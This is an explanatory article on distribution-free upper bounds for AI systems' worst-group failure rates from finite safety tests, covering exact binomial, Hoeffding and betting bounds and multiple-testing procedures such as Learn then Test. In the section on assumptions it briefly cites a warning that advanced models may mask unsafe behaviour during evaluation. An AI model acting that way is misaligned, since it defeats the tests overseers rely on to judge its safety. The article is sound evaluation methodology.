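# Distribution-free high-probability bounds on worst-group failure rates from finite safety tests

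## What does a distribution-free bound on a failure rate promise?

A safety test runs an AI system on a finite number of cases and counts the failures, and people use the results to make decisions about all the cases that nobody has run. A distribution-free bound is one way to make this statistical inference. It is a ceiling on the system's true failure rate, calculated from the test results, with a stated chance of being too low. "Distribution-free" means that the ceiling is valid for every distribution of cases, as long as the test cases are independent draws from the distribution that the claim is about. The bound suits large neural networks because it doesn't require a theory of how the system works or which inputs it is likely to fail on, and nobody has such a theory for these networks.

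Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model, and regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as their main empirical evidence. Kaur argues that such tests establish some claims but not others, and that we can calculate which.

### The system, the loss and the test sample

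The system under test is a model together with its instructions, filters and settings, all of which are frozen. Each case, such as a prompt, gets a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 is a harmless response and 1 is a full failure. The failure rate, or risk, R is the expected loss of the frozen system on a random case. If the scoring is pass/fail, R is the probability of failure. The test sample is the set of labelled cases from which testers compute the bound. Much of the literature calls it the calibration set, because researchers often use the same data to tune a threshold.

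Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot in ten languages. Testers draw 600 prompts at random in each language, 6,000 in all, and mark every answer as a pass or a failure. They find six failures: two in one language, one in each of four others, and none in the remaining five. The release rule requires a failure rate of at most 1% in every language, with 95% confidence. The observed rates are 0.1% overall and 0.33% in the worst language. These rates don't by themselves show that the chatbot meets the rule, because the limit applies to the prompts that users will send and the testers tried only a sample of 600 in each language.

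### What α and δ mean

Two numbers define the rule. The tolerance α, here 1%, is the highest failure rate the developer will accept. The error level δ, here 5%, is the highest accepted probability, over the draw of the test cases, that the guarantee is false. The confidence is 1 − δ, here 95%.

The testers compute an upper confidence bound U from the sample, by a formula which guarantees that

P(R ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ,

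and the developer releases the system only if U ≤ α. Now suppose that the true rate R is above α. A release then requires U ≤ α < R, so the bound must have come out too low, and that happens with probability at most δ. A system over the limit therefore gets through at most 5% of the time. People usually compress this into one sentence: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the tests, R is at most α.

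The compressed version makes it easy to forget that the test sample is random, while the true rate of a frozen system is fixed but unknown. Another team that drew another 6,000 prompts would count a different number of failures and get a different U, so the probability applies to the procedure of drawing, scoring and computing.

Developers often also use the test sample to choose a setting, such as the threshold at which a filter blocks an answer. The system they release then depends on the sample, so its failure rate varies from sample to sample too. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) defines risk control for this situation. A setting chosen using the data controls the risk if its R is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. The user fixes α and δ in advance, and the procedure may return nothing when no setting qualifies.

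α limits the failure rate on future cases, and δ limits the chance that an unlucky test sample makes the bound wrong. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, give the example of a region that contains 90% of future points with probability 99%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% makes a system less likely to pass by luck but does not make it safer. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems under regulation, uses the symbols differently, with α for the error level and δ for the failure threshold. It also notes that some chance of a false certificate always remains, and that regulators and legal frameworks have to allow for it.

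### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% chance of safety

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is how often such intervals would contain the true value over very many studies, if every assumption behind them were correct. A particular interval either contains the true value or does not, so a passed test does not mean "this system is within the limit with probability 95%". *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists the general form of this error as number 19 in its catalogue of statistical misreadings.

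Some arithmetic shows how far apart the two readings can be. Imagine that a regulator receives 1,000 systems, of which 990 are slightly over the limit and 10 are far below it. A valid test at δ = 5% may let through about 50 of the 990, and suppose it also passes all 10 good ones. Five in six certified systems are then over the limit, and the guarantee has held exactly. Turn the numbers around, with 990 good systems and 10 bad ones, and only about one certificate in two thousand is false. The test is the same in both cases. What differs is the mix of systems that developers submit, and the test results carry no information about that mix. Anyone who wants a probability that this particular system is safe has to add a prior distribution, meaning an assumption about how likely various failure rates were before the test. (The 50 bad systems in the first case are only slightly bad. One far over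 the limit would slip through much less often than 5% of the time.)

Experts make this mistake too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people read statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval, and about 2% recognised all six as false. Experience made almost no difference. Other researchers have criticised the methods of that questionnaire, so the exact figure is somewhat doubtful. But in two later Chinese surveys, about nine in ten respondents endorsed at least one false statement.

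### Guarantees that hold only on average over samples

Conformal prediction, a related method, turns a model's output into a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to other losses, keeping the expected loss on the next case at or below α. Both guarantees resemble a high-probability bound on the failure rate, but they average over possible test samples as well as the next case. As stated, neither limits the failure rate that follows from the one sample a developer has.

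Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the worst case that an average guarantee allows. To apply this to a release decision, suppose ten teams each draw their own sample and use it to tune a filter, with α = 10%. Nine teams get a filter that never errs, and the tenth ships one that errs on every case. The average error over the teams is exactly 10%, so the average guarantee holds. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 5% rules this out, because it allows at most 5% of samples to lead to an error rate above α, and here one in ten does.

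Bian and Barber prove that two well-known variants, full conformal prediction and the jackknife+, can come arbitrarily close to this all-or-nothing behaviour unless one assumes more about the data or the learning algorithm. Split conformal prediction, which keeps a separate sample for calibration, behaves far better. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved a bound which implies that with 1,000 calibration cases the error rate exceeds its target by more than 3.9 percentage points for at most 5% of samples. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, put the typical coverage at that sample size between 88% and 92% for a target of 90%.

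So the miss is usually small, but it is also common. In a tumour-detection experiment in *Conformal Risk Control*, the target was a 10% rate of missed tumour pixels, and over 1,000 random splits of the data the measured rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the spread was roughly bell-shaped, about 45% of the splits came out above 10%, though some of that is measurement noise, since each check used only 781 images. The average guarantee suits somebody who recalibrates every week and cares about the long run, and it needs less data. But a release decision rests on one sample, and a guarantee that lets the rate exceed the target nearly half the time is too weak for a hard limit. Interest in guarantees that hold for the sample in hand is growing within conformal prediction, according to *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026).

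### Where the guarantee comes from

The high-probability version is the older of the two. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, gave limits for an unknown proportion that are correct in a specified percentage of "repeated samples". Their interval's coverage never falls below the stated confidence, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports that some regulatory authorities insist on exact intervals for that reason. In the 1940s Samuel Wilks and Abraham Wald developed tolerance regions, which contain a chosen share of a population with a chosen probability. Vovk recalls that classical statistics came to distinguish two kinds of tolerance region, one that reaches its share on average and one that reaches it with high probability.

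Conformal prediction, which Vovk and his collaborators developed in the late 1990s, began with guarantees that hold on average. In 2021, Bates and colleagues returned to guarantees that hold with high probability and extended them from the rate at which prediction sets miss the answer to general losses, provided the loss never increases as the set grows. Later that year, Learn then Test removed this condition by treating each candidate setting as a hypothesis to test (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, published in 2025 in the *Annals of Applied Statistics*).

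### Averages over cases: groups and tails

A high-probability guarantee accounts for unlucky samples, but R is still an average over cases and can hide large differences between groups. Suppose one language supplies 90% of a chatbot's prompts and fails on 0.5% of them, while a second language supplies the other 10% and fails on 5%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%, so the system meets a 1% limit even though speakers of the second language face a failure rate five times that limit. More testing does not help, because with a million prompts the overall bound would settle just above 0.95% and the release would go ahead with even more confidence. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that errs for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that both men and women could be unhappy with calling 5% the probability of error.

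The remedy is to make the claim about groups. A group's share, ε, is the fraction of all cases that belong to it. The worst-group failure rate is the largest failure rate among a stated collection of groups. The chatbot's release rule is of this type and requires ten claims to be true together, so the 5% error level has to cover all ten.

When losses are graded, an average can also hide how severe the worst losses are. If one system has a loss of 0.01 on every case, and another has no loss on 99 cases out of 100 and the maximum loss of 1 on the other, both have R = 0.01. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst stated fraction of cases. Over the worst 1%, it is 0.01 for the first system and 1 for the second. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes this criticism of AI evaluation in general, since excellent average performance can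 occur alongside rare but severe failures.

### What has to be true

A distribution-free bound still depends on assumptions, although the name can suggest otherwise. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops certificates for AI agents on multi-step tasks, identifies the certificates' main risk as people using them as unconditional safety claims, when they depend on assumptions that the audits do not test. A bound on a failure rate depends on four assumptions.

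The test cases have to be independent draws. If testers wrote 60 prompts in each language and used ten wordings of each, they would have 600 test cases per language but far fewer than 600 independent draws.

The later cases must come from the same distribution as the test cases. Bates and colleagues stress that the training data may come from anywhere and only the calibration data and the later data must match. In the chatbot test, even the overall rate depends on this, because equal samples from ten languages represent traffic split evenly among them, and real traffic rarely is. The system must also behave the same way in later use as it did in the test, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* warns that advanced models may mask unsafe behaviour during evaluation.

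The bound is guaranteed to cover the true failure rate only if the labels are correct. If a grader misses half of the failures, the bound is still valid, but only for the rate of failures that the grader detects. Kaur goes further and argues that a harm rate is a joint property of the model, the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

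Finally, the system and the rule have to be fixed before testing. If the developer patches the chatbot after reading the six failures, the old sample is not a fresh test of the new system, because the patch was made to fit that sample. The same problem arises when testers keep drawing prompts until the count looks good, or merge two languages into one group after seeing where the failures fell.

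## How is the bound computed from test results?

If a system's true failure rate is p and the testers draw n cases independently, the system passes each case with probability 1 − p and passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. A system that fails on 1% of cases passes all of 100 cases about 37% of the time, so that result is weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The same system passes all of 600 cases only about 0.24% of the time.

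The upper bound U is the failure rate at which a clean run has probability exactly δ:

(1 − U)^n = δ, so U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

With 600 clean cases and δ = 5%, U is 0.498%. A system with a higher failure rate would pass all 600 cases less than 5% of the time.

For small rates, ln(1 − U) is very close to −U, so the formula becomes U ≈ ln(1/δ)/n. Since ln 20 is 2.996, the 95% bound after n tests with no failures is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99% confidence the numerator is 4.6, so reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the bound by only about half.

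The bound is distribution-free because the distribution of prompts affects the number of failures only through R. Each random case is scored pass or fail, so it behaves like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "failure" with probability R, however complicated the distribution is.

### When some cases fail

With k failures, the bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ:

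Σ C(n, i) · U^i · (1 − U)^(n−i) = δ, summing over i from 0 to k.

This is Clopper and Pearson's upper limit. For k above zero, the equation generally has no simple solution, but U equals the 1 − δ quantile of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, which any statistics package can compute. The Beta distribution arises because each test case can be represented by an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which counts as a failure if it falls below p. There are k or fewer failures exactly when the (k + 1)-th smallest number is at least p, and that number follows Beta(k + 1, n − k).

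For the chatbot's six failures in 6,000 prompts, the 95% quantile of Beta(7, 5994) is 0.197%, so the upper bound on the overall failure rate is about 0.20%, twice the observed rate. A direct check agrees. At a true rate of 0.2% testers would expect 12 failures, and they would see six or fewer about 4.6% of the time. At 0.19% they would see six or fewer about 6.3% of the time. (The testers fixed 600 prompts per language, so the count is not exactly binomial if the languages differ. Fixing the shares makes such a low count less likely, if anything, and the limit stays valid.)

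The rule of three extends in the same way to tests with failures. The 95% bound is roughly 3.0/n after no failures, 4.7/n after one, 6.3/n after two and 11.8/n after six. The chatbot's 0.20% is still an average over the ten languages, so it is not enough to decide whether the chatbot meets the release rule.

Software often returns a two-sided interval, which uses half of δ for a lower limit that isn't needed for a release decision. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) gives the Clopper–Pearson formula in this two-sided form. For the chatbot, the interval's upper end is 0.218%, which is a valid bound but higher than necessary.

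### Why the normal approximation misleads near zero

Language-model evaluations that include error bars typically base them on the central limit theorem, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025). The usual formula for the upper bound adds a multiple of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) to the observed failure rate p̂. If no test case fails, both terms are zero, so the upper bound is 0% whether there were three cases or 3,000.

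This makes the interval unreliable at the low failure rates that safety tests deal with. McGrath and Burke calculated how often the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate with about 600 cases. It did so 94.5% of the time at a true rate of 10%, but only 45.2% at 0.1% and 5.8% at 0.01%. Coverage is so low at 0.1% because about 55% of samples of 600 contain no failures, and each of those gives a zero-width interval at zero.

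The normal formula can still give too low a bound when the test finds a few failures. For six failures in 6,000 tests, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.167%. If the true rate were 0.17%, six or fewer failures would occur about 12% of the time, so the bound would be too low more than twice as often as the 5% allowed.

Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal formula is unsuitable for small samples, but they consider Clopper–Pearson too conservative to recommend as the replacement. They prefer either the Wilson interval, a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. In their simulations, they draw the true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1 and measure how often each interval contains it on average. That is a reasonable criterion for describing a benchmark score.

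A release rule needs the stated confidence at every possible failure rate, which the Wilson bound does not provide. After no failures in 600 tests, its one-sided 95% bound is 0.449%. A system with a true failure rate just above that would pass all 600 tests 6.7% of the time, so the bound is too low more than 5% of the time. The uniform-prior bound is the 95% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), which differs from Clopper–Pearson's upper limit by one extra passing case. For the chatbot, the two agree to three decimal places of a percent, so the choice between them hardly matters here.

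The Clopper–Pearson bound is conservative because failures are counted in whole numbers. No interval can have exactly the stated coverage when the data are binomial (Thulin, 2012, *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*). With 600 cases, the lowest possible 95% bound is 0.498%. If a system's true failure rate is lower than that, the bound always holds, so its actual coverage is 100%.

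### The bound as a p-value

Testers can also pick a rate r and test the hypothesis that the true rate is r or more. The p-value is the probability of seeing no more failures than they observed if the true rate were exactly r. For six failures in 6,000, the p-value is 6.3% at r = 0.19%, 4.6% at r = 0.2%, and below one in 10^18 at r = 1%.

The p-value falls as r rises and reaches 5% at r = 0.197%, which is U. Rejecting the hypothesis "the rate is above α" when its p-value is at most δ is therefore the same decision as releasing when U is at most α. Bates and colleagues prove more generally that any valid limit on the chance of so low an average loss gives both a p-value and an upper bound.

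A p-value is valid if, when the hypothesis is true, it falls at or below any number u with probability at most u. Each p-value tests a single limit, while U covers every possible limit at once. P-values are more convenient for testing many hypotheses together, so Learn then Test, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, uses them.

### Graded losses

Graders may instead score answers on a scale, with 0.1 for a mildly rude answer and 1 for usable instructions to do harm. The total loss is then no longer a count, so the binomial formula does not apply. Many distributions of losses share the same average, and the bound has to hold for all of them.

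Hoeffding's inequality handles this with one line. If R̂ is the average loss in the sample, the probability that R̂ falls short of R by x or more is at most exp(−2nx²). Setting this equal to δ gives

U = R̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For the chatbot, the bound is 0.10% + 1.58% = 1.68%, more than eight times the Clopper–Pearson bound and above the 1% limit. The added margin depends only on n and δ, so even when failures are rare, it is as wide as it has to be for a system that fails half the time, whose results vary most from sample to sample.

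To certify a limit α from a test with no failures, the simple Hoeffding bound needs ln(1/δ)/(2α²) cases, while Clopper–Pearson needs ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − α)), which is about ln(1/δ)/α. At α = 1% and δ = 5%, Hoeffding needs 14,979 cases and Clopper–Pearson needs 299. Zhou and Wang (2026) derive both formulas in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* and show that Clopper–Pearson needs about 2α times as many cases as Hoeffding, so its relative advantage grows as α gets smaller.

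Hoeffding also proved a sharper form, and Bates and colleagues combine it with an inequality due to Bentkus. In the p-value form that Angelopoulos and colleagues use, for an average loss R̂ below α, the result is

p = min{ exp(−n · h(R̂, α)), e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉) },

where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), Bin(n, α) is the number of failures in n cases at rate α, and ⌈nR̂⌉ is the total loss rounded up to a whole number. The second term amounts to treating the total loss as a count of full failures and then multiplying the probability by e, about 2.72, as the price of allowing every other distribution. For a clean run the first term equals (1 − α)^n exactly, so Hoeffding–Bentkus needs 299 cases as well. For a total loss of six in 6,000 it gives an upper bound of 0.23%.

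All of this requires a cap on the loss. Bates and colleagues show that if losses can be arbitrarily large, any upper bound that is valid for every distribution must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because an extreme loss too rare to appear in the sample could still dominate the average.

### A bound built from bets

Hoeffding–Bentkus uses only the average loss, so it cannot take advantage of losses that are small and steady. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) avoids this limitation by treating the test as a series of bets. Below is the one-sided version that Bates and colleagues adapted for upper bounds.

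Imagine a gambler who wants to discredit the hypothesis that the failure rate is r or more. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before each case they choose a stake ν between 0 and 1, which may depend on earlier results but not on the coming one. The case then gets its loss L, and the wealth is multiplied by

1 + ν(r − L).

With r = 1% and a stake of 1/2, each pass multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.005 and each full failure multiplies it by 0.505.

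If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average factor is 0.99 × 1.005 + 0.01 × 0.505 = 1, so the game is fair. If the true rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. Varying the stakes can't change this, because the gambler must set each stake before seeing the result, so the expected wealth under the hypothesis never exceeds 1. If the final wealth were at least 20 with a probability above 5%, its average would exceed 20 × 5% = 1, which is impossible. The same argument works for a gambler who stops on first reaching 20, so the chance of *ever* reaching 20 is also at most 5%. This result is Ville's inequality, and it lets testers use the highest wealth reached during testing instead of the final wealth.

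Large wealth is therefore evidence against the hypothesis, and we reject it when the wealth reaches 1/δ. In the chatbot test, a gambler with a constant stake of 1/2 against r = 1% ends with 1.005^5994 × 0.505^6, or about 160 billion.

The gambler plays a separate game against every possible rate r, with the same stakes in each. A larger r makes every factor larger, so the gambler's wealth passes 20 in exactly the games where r is above some cut-off, and this cut-off is the bound U. The bound is too low only if the wealth passed 20 in the game against the true rate, which happens at most 5% of the time. For the chatbot, the final wealth is about 6 at r = 0.2% and about 21 at r = 0.24%, so U is just under 0.24%.

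The stakes affect how tight the bound is but not whether it is valid. With a stake of 1 on every case, 302 clean cases are enough to certify a 1% limit, compared with 601 at a stake of 1/2. But with a stake of 1, a full failure multiplies the wealth by r, which removes nearly all of it when r is small. Six full failures in 6,000 cases would then give a bound of 0.57%, based on the final wealth. The largest stake that keeps wealth from going negative is 1/(1 − r). At that stake, a clean run leads to a wealth of (1 − r)^(−n), which reaches 1/δ exactly when (1 − r)^n = δ. The zero-failure formula at the start of this section is therefore the bound from betting the largest allowed stake on every case.

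Testers may not pick the stake that looks best after seeing the losses. Bates and colleagues instead set it case by case, at

ν = min{1, √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n · σ̂²))},

where σ̂² is a running estimate of the variance from earlier losses. Small, steady losses lead to large stakes. Suppose that the 6,000 answers contain 60 mild failures with a loss of 0.1 each and no full failures. The average loss is still 0.1%, so Hoeffding–Bentkus still gives 0.23%. A stake of 1, which the formula soon reaches here, gives about 0.16%.

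The formula can do badly when results are pass/fail and failures are rare. In a test the size of the chatbot's, about 410 passes in a row raise the stake to 1, and the next failure then takes nearly all the wealth. To protect against this, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend capping stakes at a half or three quarters of the largest permissible stake. The order of the cases also matters. Zhou and Wang shuffle theirs before betting, because sorting them by the detector's estimate of how likely an error was would give the gambler information about the next case.

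Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that Hoeffding's bound also corresponds to a betting game, but one with the odds against the gambler, whose wealth tends to shrink even when the hypothesis is exactly true. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) likewise treats the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals as special cases of betting.

### Which bound to use

The table shows each method applied to pass/fail scores at 95% confidence. The empirical Bernstein bound is an older method that estimates the variance from the sample.

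| Method | Upper bound for 6 failures in 6,000 | Clean cases needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | 1.68% | 14,979 |
| Betting, stake of 1 throughout | 0.57% | 302 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.35% | 862 |
| Betting, stake of 1/2 throughout | 0.24% | 601 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.23% | 299 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.20% | 299 |

Clopper–Pearson is the clear choice for pass/fail scores because it uses the exact distribution of the count, and Bates and colleagues recommend always using it for them. Zhou and Wang's simulation also supports this choice, though at a much higher failure rate. With a true rate of 10% and 200 cases, the average 95% bound was 14.3% for Clopper–Pearson, 15.6% for betting and 18.7% for Hoeffding.

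For graded losses, the betting bound is usually the tightest. Bates and colleagues compared the methods on a million simulated samples per setting, with 100 to 10,000 cases per sample and average losses of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Betting gave the tightest bounds for every graded distribution they tried. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) also describes it as typically tighter than any other bound with proven validity in finite samples. These findings come from simulations and don't prove that betting is always tightest. On pass/fail losses, Hoeffding–Bentkus was tighter more often when the average loss or δ was small.

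Hoeffding–Bentkus is therefore a sensible choice when most graded losses are close to 0 or 1. It is also easy to audit, because anyone can recompute it from the average loss and the number of cases, without knowing the order of the cases or the rule for the stakes. The simple Hoeffding bound is useful mainly for teaching and rough algebra. At limits of 1% or less, it requires so many cases that a good system will often fail to qualify.

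None of these bounds accounts for choosing a setting using the same sample. If a developer computes U for twenty filter thresholds and keeps the threshold with the lowest U, the chance that this bound is too low can be much larger than 5%.

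## How does Learn then Test certify one setting out of many?

The setting that does best on a test sample usually does so partly by luck. Suppose all twenty of a developer's filter thresholds have true failure rates slightly above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If the results were independent, the probability that at least one threshold passes would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Developers normally test every threshold on the same prompts, so the results are correlated, and the actual probability depends on how strongly. It may be near 5% if the thresholds hardly differ, but developers can't assume it will be.

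Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, measured the effect on 5,037 heart-rhythm alarms from intensive-care monitors, most of them false. Their software silences alarms that look false, and the limit was that at most 5% of the silenced alarms may be genuine. When they kept the largest threshold whose observed rate met the limit, the rate on held-out alarms exceeded 5% in two thirds of the runs. An exact bound for each threshold, with no allowance for the number of thresholds, still led to overruns in 3 of the 14 runs where any threshold passed. With Learn then Test there were none. (The runs share one dataset and the held-out rates are noisy, so these figures are rough.)

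### The procedure

Learn then Test certifies the settings around a trained model without changing the model. A setting, written λ, can be a refusal threshold, a system prompt or a combination of several filters. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the following steps, with α and δ fixed in advance.

1. List the candidate settings λ₁, …, λ_N before looking at the test sample.
2. For each setting, state the hypothesis that it is unsafe: R(λ) > α.
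3. Run every setting on the test sample and compute a valid p-value for each hypothesis, by Clopper–Pearson for pass/fail scores or Hoeffding–Bentkus for graded ones.
4. Decide which hypotheses to reject, using a rule that keeps the family-wise error rate at or below δ. This is the probability of making at least one false certification among all those attempted. The settings whose hypotheses fall are certified.
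5. Choose any certified setting.

The theorem is that

P(R(λ) ≤ α for every certified λ) ≥ 1 − δ.

An unsafe setting can enter the certified set only if the rule rejects a true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most δ. Otherwise, every setting in the set is safe, so the developer can choose among them by any method. For example, they can use the same test sample to find the setting that answers the most questions, although reusing data this way would normally be a problem.

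The list in step 1 has to include every setting that the developer tried on the test sample. If they informally try forty prompts on that sample, drop thirty-five that did badly and run the procedure on the other five, the guarantee doesn't hold. Prompts that they tried and dropped using other data can be left off the list without affecting the guarantee.

### Dividing the error level equally

The simplest rule for step 4 is the Bonferroni correction, which certifies a setting if its p-value is at most δ/N. Each unsafe setting then passes with probability at most δ/N, and there are at most N of them, so the chance that any passes is at most N × δ/N = δ. This bound holds however the results are related, so all the settings can be tested on the same prompts. For pass/fail scores, the rule amounts to computing the Clopper–Pearson bound at confidence 1 − δ/N and comparing it with α. *Stability-Compensated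 Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for twenty thresholds.

Correcting for multiple settings requires modestly more test cases if some setting has no failures. Certifying a 1% limit at 95% confidence then takes 299 cases with one setting, 459 with five, 597 with twenty and 986 with a thousand, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of settings. But real settings have some failures, and whether any of them passes can then depend on the correction.

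A fine grid is more likely to contain a very good policy, but it can also leave no policy certified. Syed and Yasaei saw this with their alarms. They had declared a grid of 885 policies by crossing 59 thresholds on the probability that an alarm is genuine with 15 on signal quality. In a strict version of the test, with separate data for selection and certification, they certified a policy in 1 of 15 runs with this grid and in 7 with a grid of 30 policies. When they also used the selection data to choose the grid, they certified a policy in 8 of the 15 runs. They devised that rule after seeing the poor result with the large grid, so the last figure is exploratory.

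A refinement called Holm's method relaxes the level for the remaining settings each time one passes. If Bonferroni certifies nothing, neither does Holm's method, because the smallest p-value must still be at most δ/N. Across 432 combinations of run and limit, the additional settings it certified let Syed and Yasaei silence at most 0.87 percentage points more of the false alarms than Bonferroni did.

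### Testing in a fixed order

Fixed-sequence testing uses the developer's knowledge, often available beforehand, of which settings are likely to be safest. The developer writes down an order, usually from the most cautious setting to the least, and tests each setting in turn at the full level δ. The developer stops at the first setting that fails and certifies every setting before it.

This procedure needs no correction for multiple tests, even if the developer runs a hundred of them at 5% each. The developer can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe setting in the order passes its test, because a failure there keeps them from reaching the later ones. That setting passes with probability at most δ. Since the data don't affect which unsafe setting comes first, the probability of certifying any unsafe setting is also at most δ.

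Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026) give this argument in *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* and apply it to memory use. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed. Discarding some of them saves memory but can make its answers worse. The researchers required that at most 5% of requests lose more than ten points of quality on a 100-point scale. They started by keeping 80% of the stored results and lowered that share in steps of five percentage points, testing each setting on 1,200 requests.

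In a test of 1,200 requests, a 5% rate would be 60 bad requests, but a setting passes at 95% confidence only with 47 or fewer. For each of four compression methods on one Llama model, the setting that failed and ended the walk had between 48 and 58 bad requests, so a developer who looked only at observed rates would have accepted all four. For one method, the setting chosen from the observed rate alone degraded 64 of 1,200 fresh requests (5.33%), while the certified setting degraded 48 (4.00%). This difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

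The order affects how much the developer can certify, but not whether the guarantee holds. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses the method to decide when a reasoning model may stop reasoning, and it fixes the candidates and their order before anyone sees a calibration label.

A cautious start can still fail when the limit applies only to the cases on which a system acts, because the strictest threshold leaves very few cases to test. In 15 of 18 runs at the 5% limit, Syed and Yasaei's walk would have ended at its first step, because the lowest threshold silenced no alarms and so gave no evidence about silenced alarms. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of when medical language models should abstain, uses a Bonferroni grid instead of fixed-sequence testing, because one wrong answer among the few most confident ones would end the walk with nothing certified. None of the study's 50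 random splits exceeded the limit.

### Five thresholds by hand

Take one language from the chatbot test, with 600 prompts, a 1% limit and 95% confidence. Suppose the developer hasn't settled on a refusal threshold yet and wants to compare five, from A, the strictest, to E, the most permissive. If a threshold's true failure rate is exactly 1%, the probabilities of small counts are

- no failures: 0.99^600 = 0.24%
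- one failure: 600 × 0.01 × 0.99^599 = 1.46%
- two failures: 179,700 × 0.01² × 0.99^598 = 4.41%

The p-value is the running total: 0.24% after no failures, 1.70% after one and 6.11% after two. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Threshold | Harmless prompts answered | Failures in 600 | p-value | Bonferroni, level 1% | Fixed sequence, level 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 0.24% | certified | certified |
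| B | 80% | 0 | 0.24% | certified | certified |
| C | 88% | 1 | 1.70% | not certified | certified |
| D | 93% | 2 | 6.11% | not certified | fails, testing stops |
| E | 97% | 4 | 28.4% | not certified | not tested |

(The Bonferroni level is 5%/5 = 1%, which equals the limit on the failure rate only by coincidence.)

All five observed rates are below 1%, but releasing E on that basis would ignore sampling error. A threshold with a true rate of exactly 1% would have an observed rate at least as low as E's more than a quarter of the time. Bonferroni certifies A and B, and the developer would choose B because it answers more prompts. Fixed-sequence testing also certifies C, so the developer can release a chatbot that answers 88% of harmless prompts instead of 80%.

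Testing all five thresholds at the full 5% level with no stopping rule would certify the same three here. The two approaches differ when a later threshold passes after an earlier one fails. If D had failed and E had passed, uncorrected testing would have certified E, but the fixed sequence would have stopped before reaching it. If the developer had chosen the order from E to A, the first test would have failed and the fixed sequence would have certified nothing.

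### Passing the error level along a graph

Graphical testing, which medical statisticians devised for clinical trials, covers the cases in between. The developer gives each setting a starting share of δ and draws arrows between settings. The developer certifies a setting if its p-value is at most its current share. That setting's share then moves along its arrows to uncertified settings, which makes them easier to certify. The process ends when no remaining setting passes. Fixed-sequence testing is the special case where all of δ starts on the first setting and each setting has a single arrow to the next.

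Suppose threshold B had two failures instead of none. This can happen if the chatbot rewrites each blocked answer, because a rewrite can itself be harmful. Fixed-sequence testing would stop at B and certify only A. Bonferroni would also certify only A. Now suppose A and C start with 2.5% each, with arrows from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. A passes and its 2.5% moves to B, which fails with a p-value of 6.11%. But C has its own 2.5% and passes with a p-value of 1.70%, so the developer can certify C as well as A. C's 2.5% then moves to D, which fails, and the process ends.

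The total stays within δ because shares move only out of settings that have passed. Before the first false certification, every setting that has passed is safe. The unsafe settings' combined share is therefore no larger than it would be if every safe setting had passed and its share had been redistributed, and even then it is at most δ. Adding up the probabilities, as in Bonferroni, gives the guarantee.

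The developer has to draw the graph before seeing the results, which is hard when the settings have no natural order. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest using one part of the data to find a promising path through the settings and the rest to test along it. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) describes a simpler hedge that assigns half of δ to Holm's method and half to a fixed sequence. It was the only rule compared there that did not collapse on any of three document collections.

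### Monotone risks and uniform bounds

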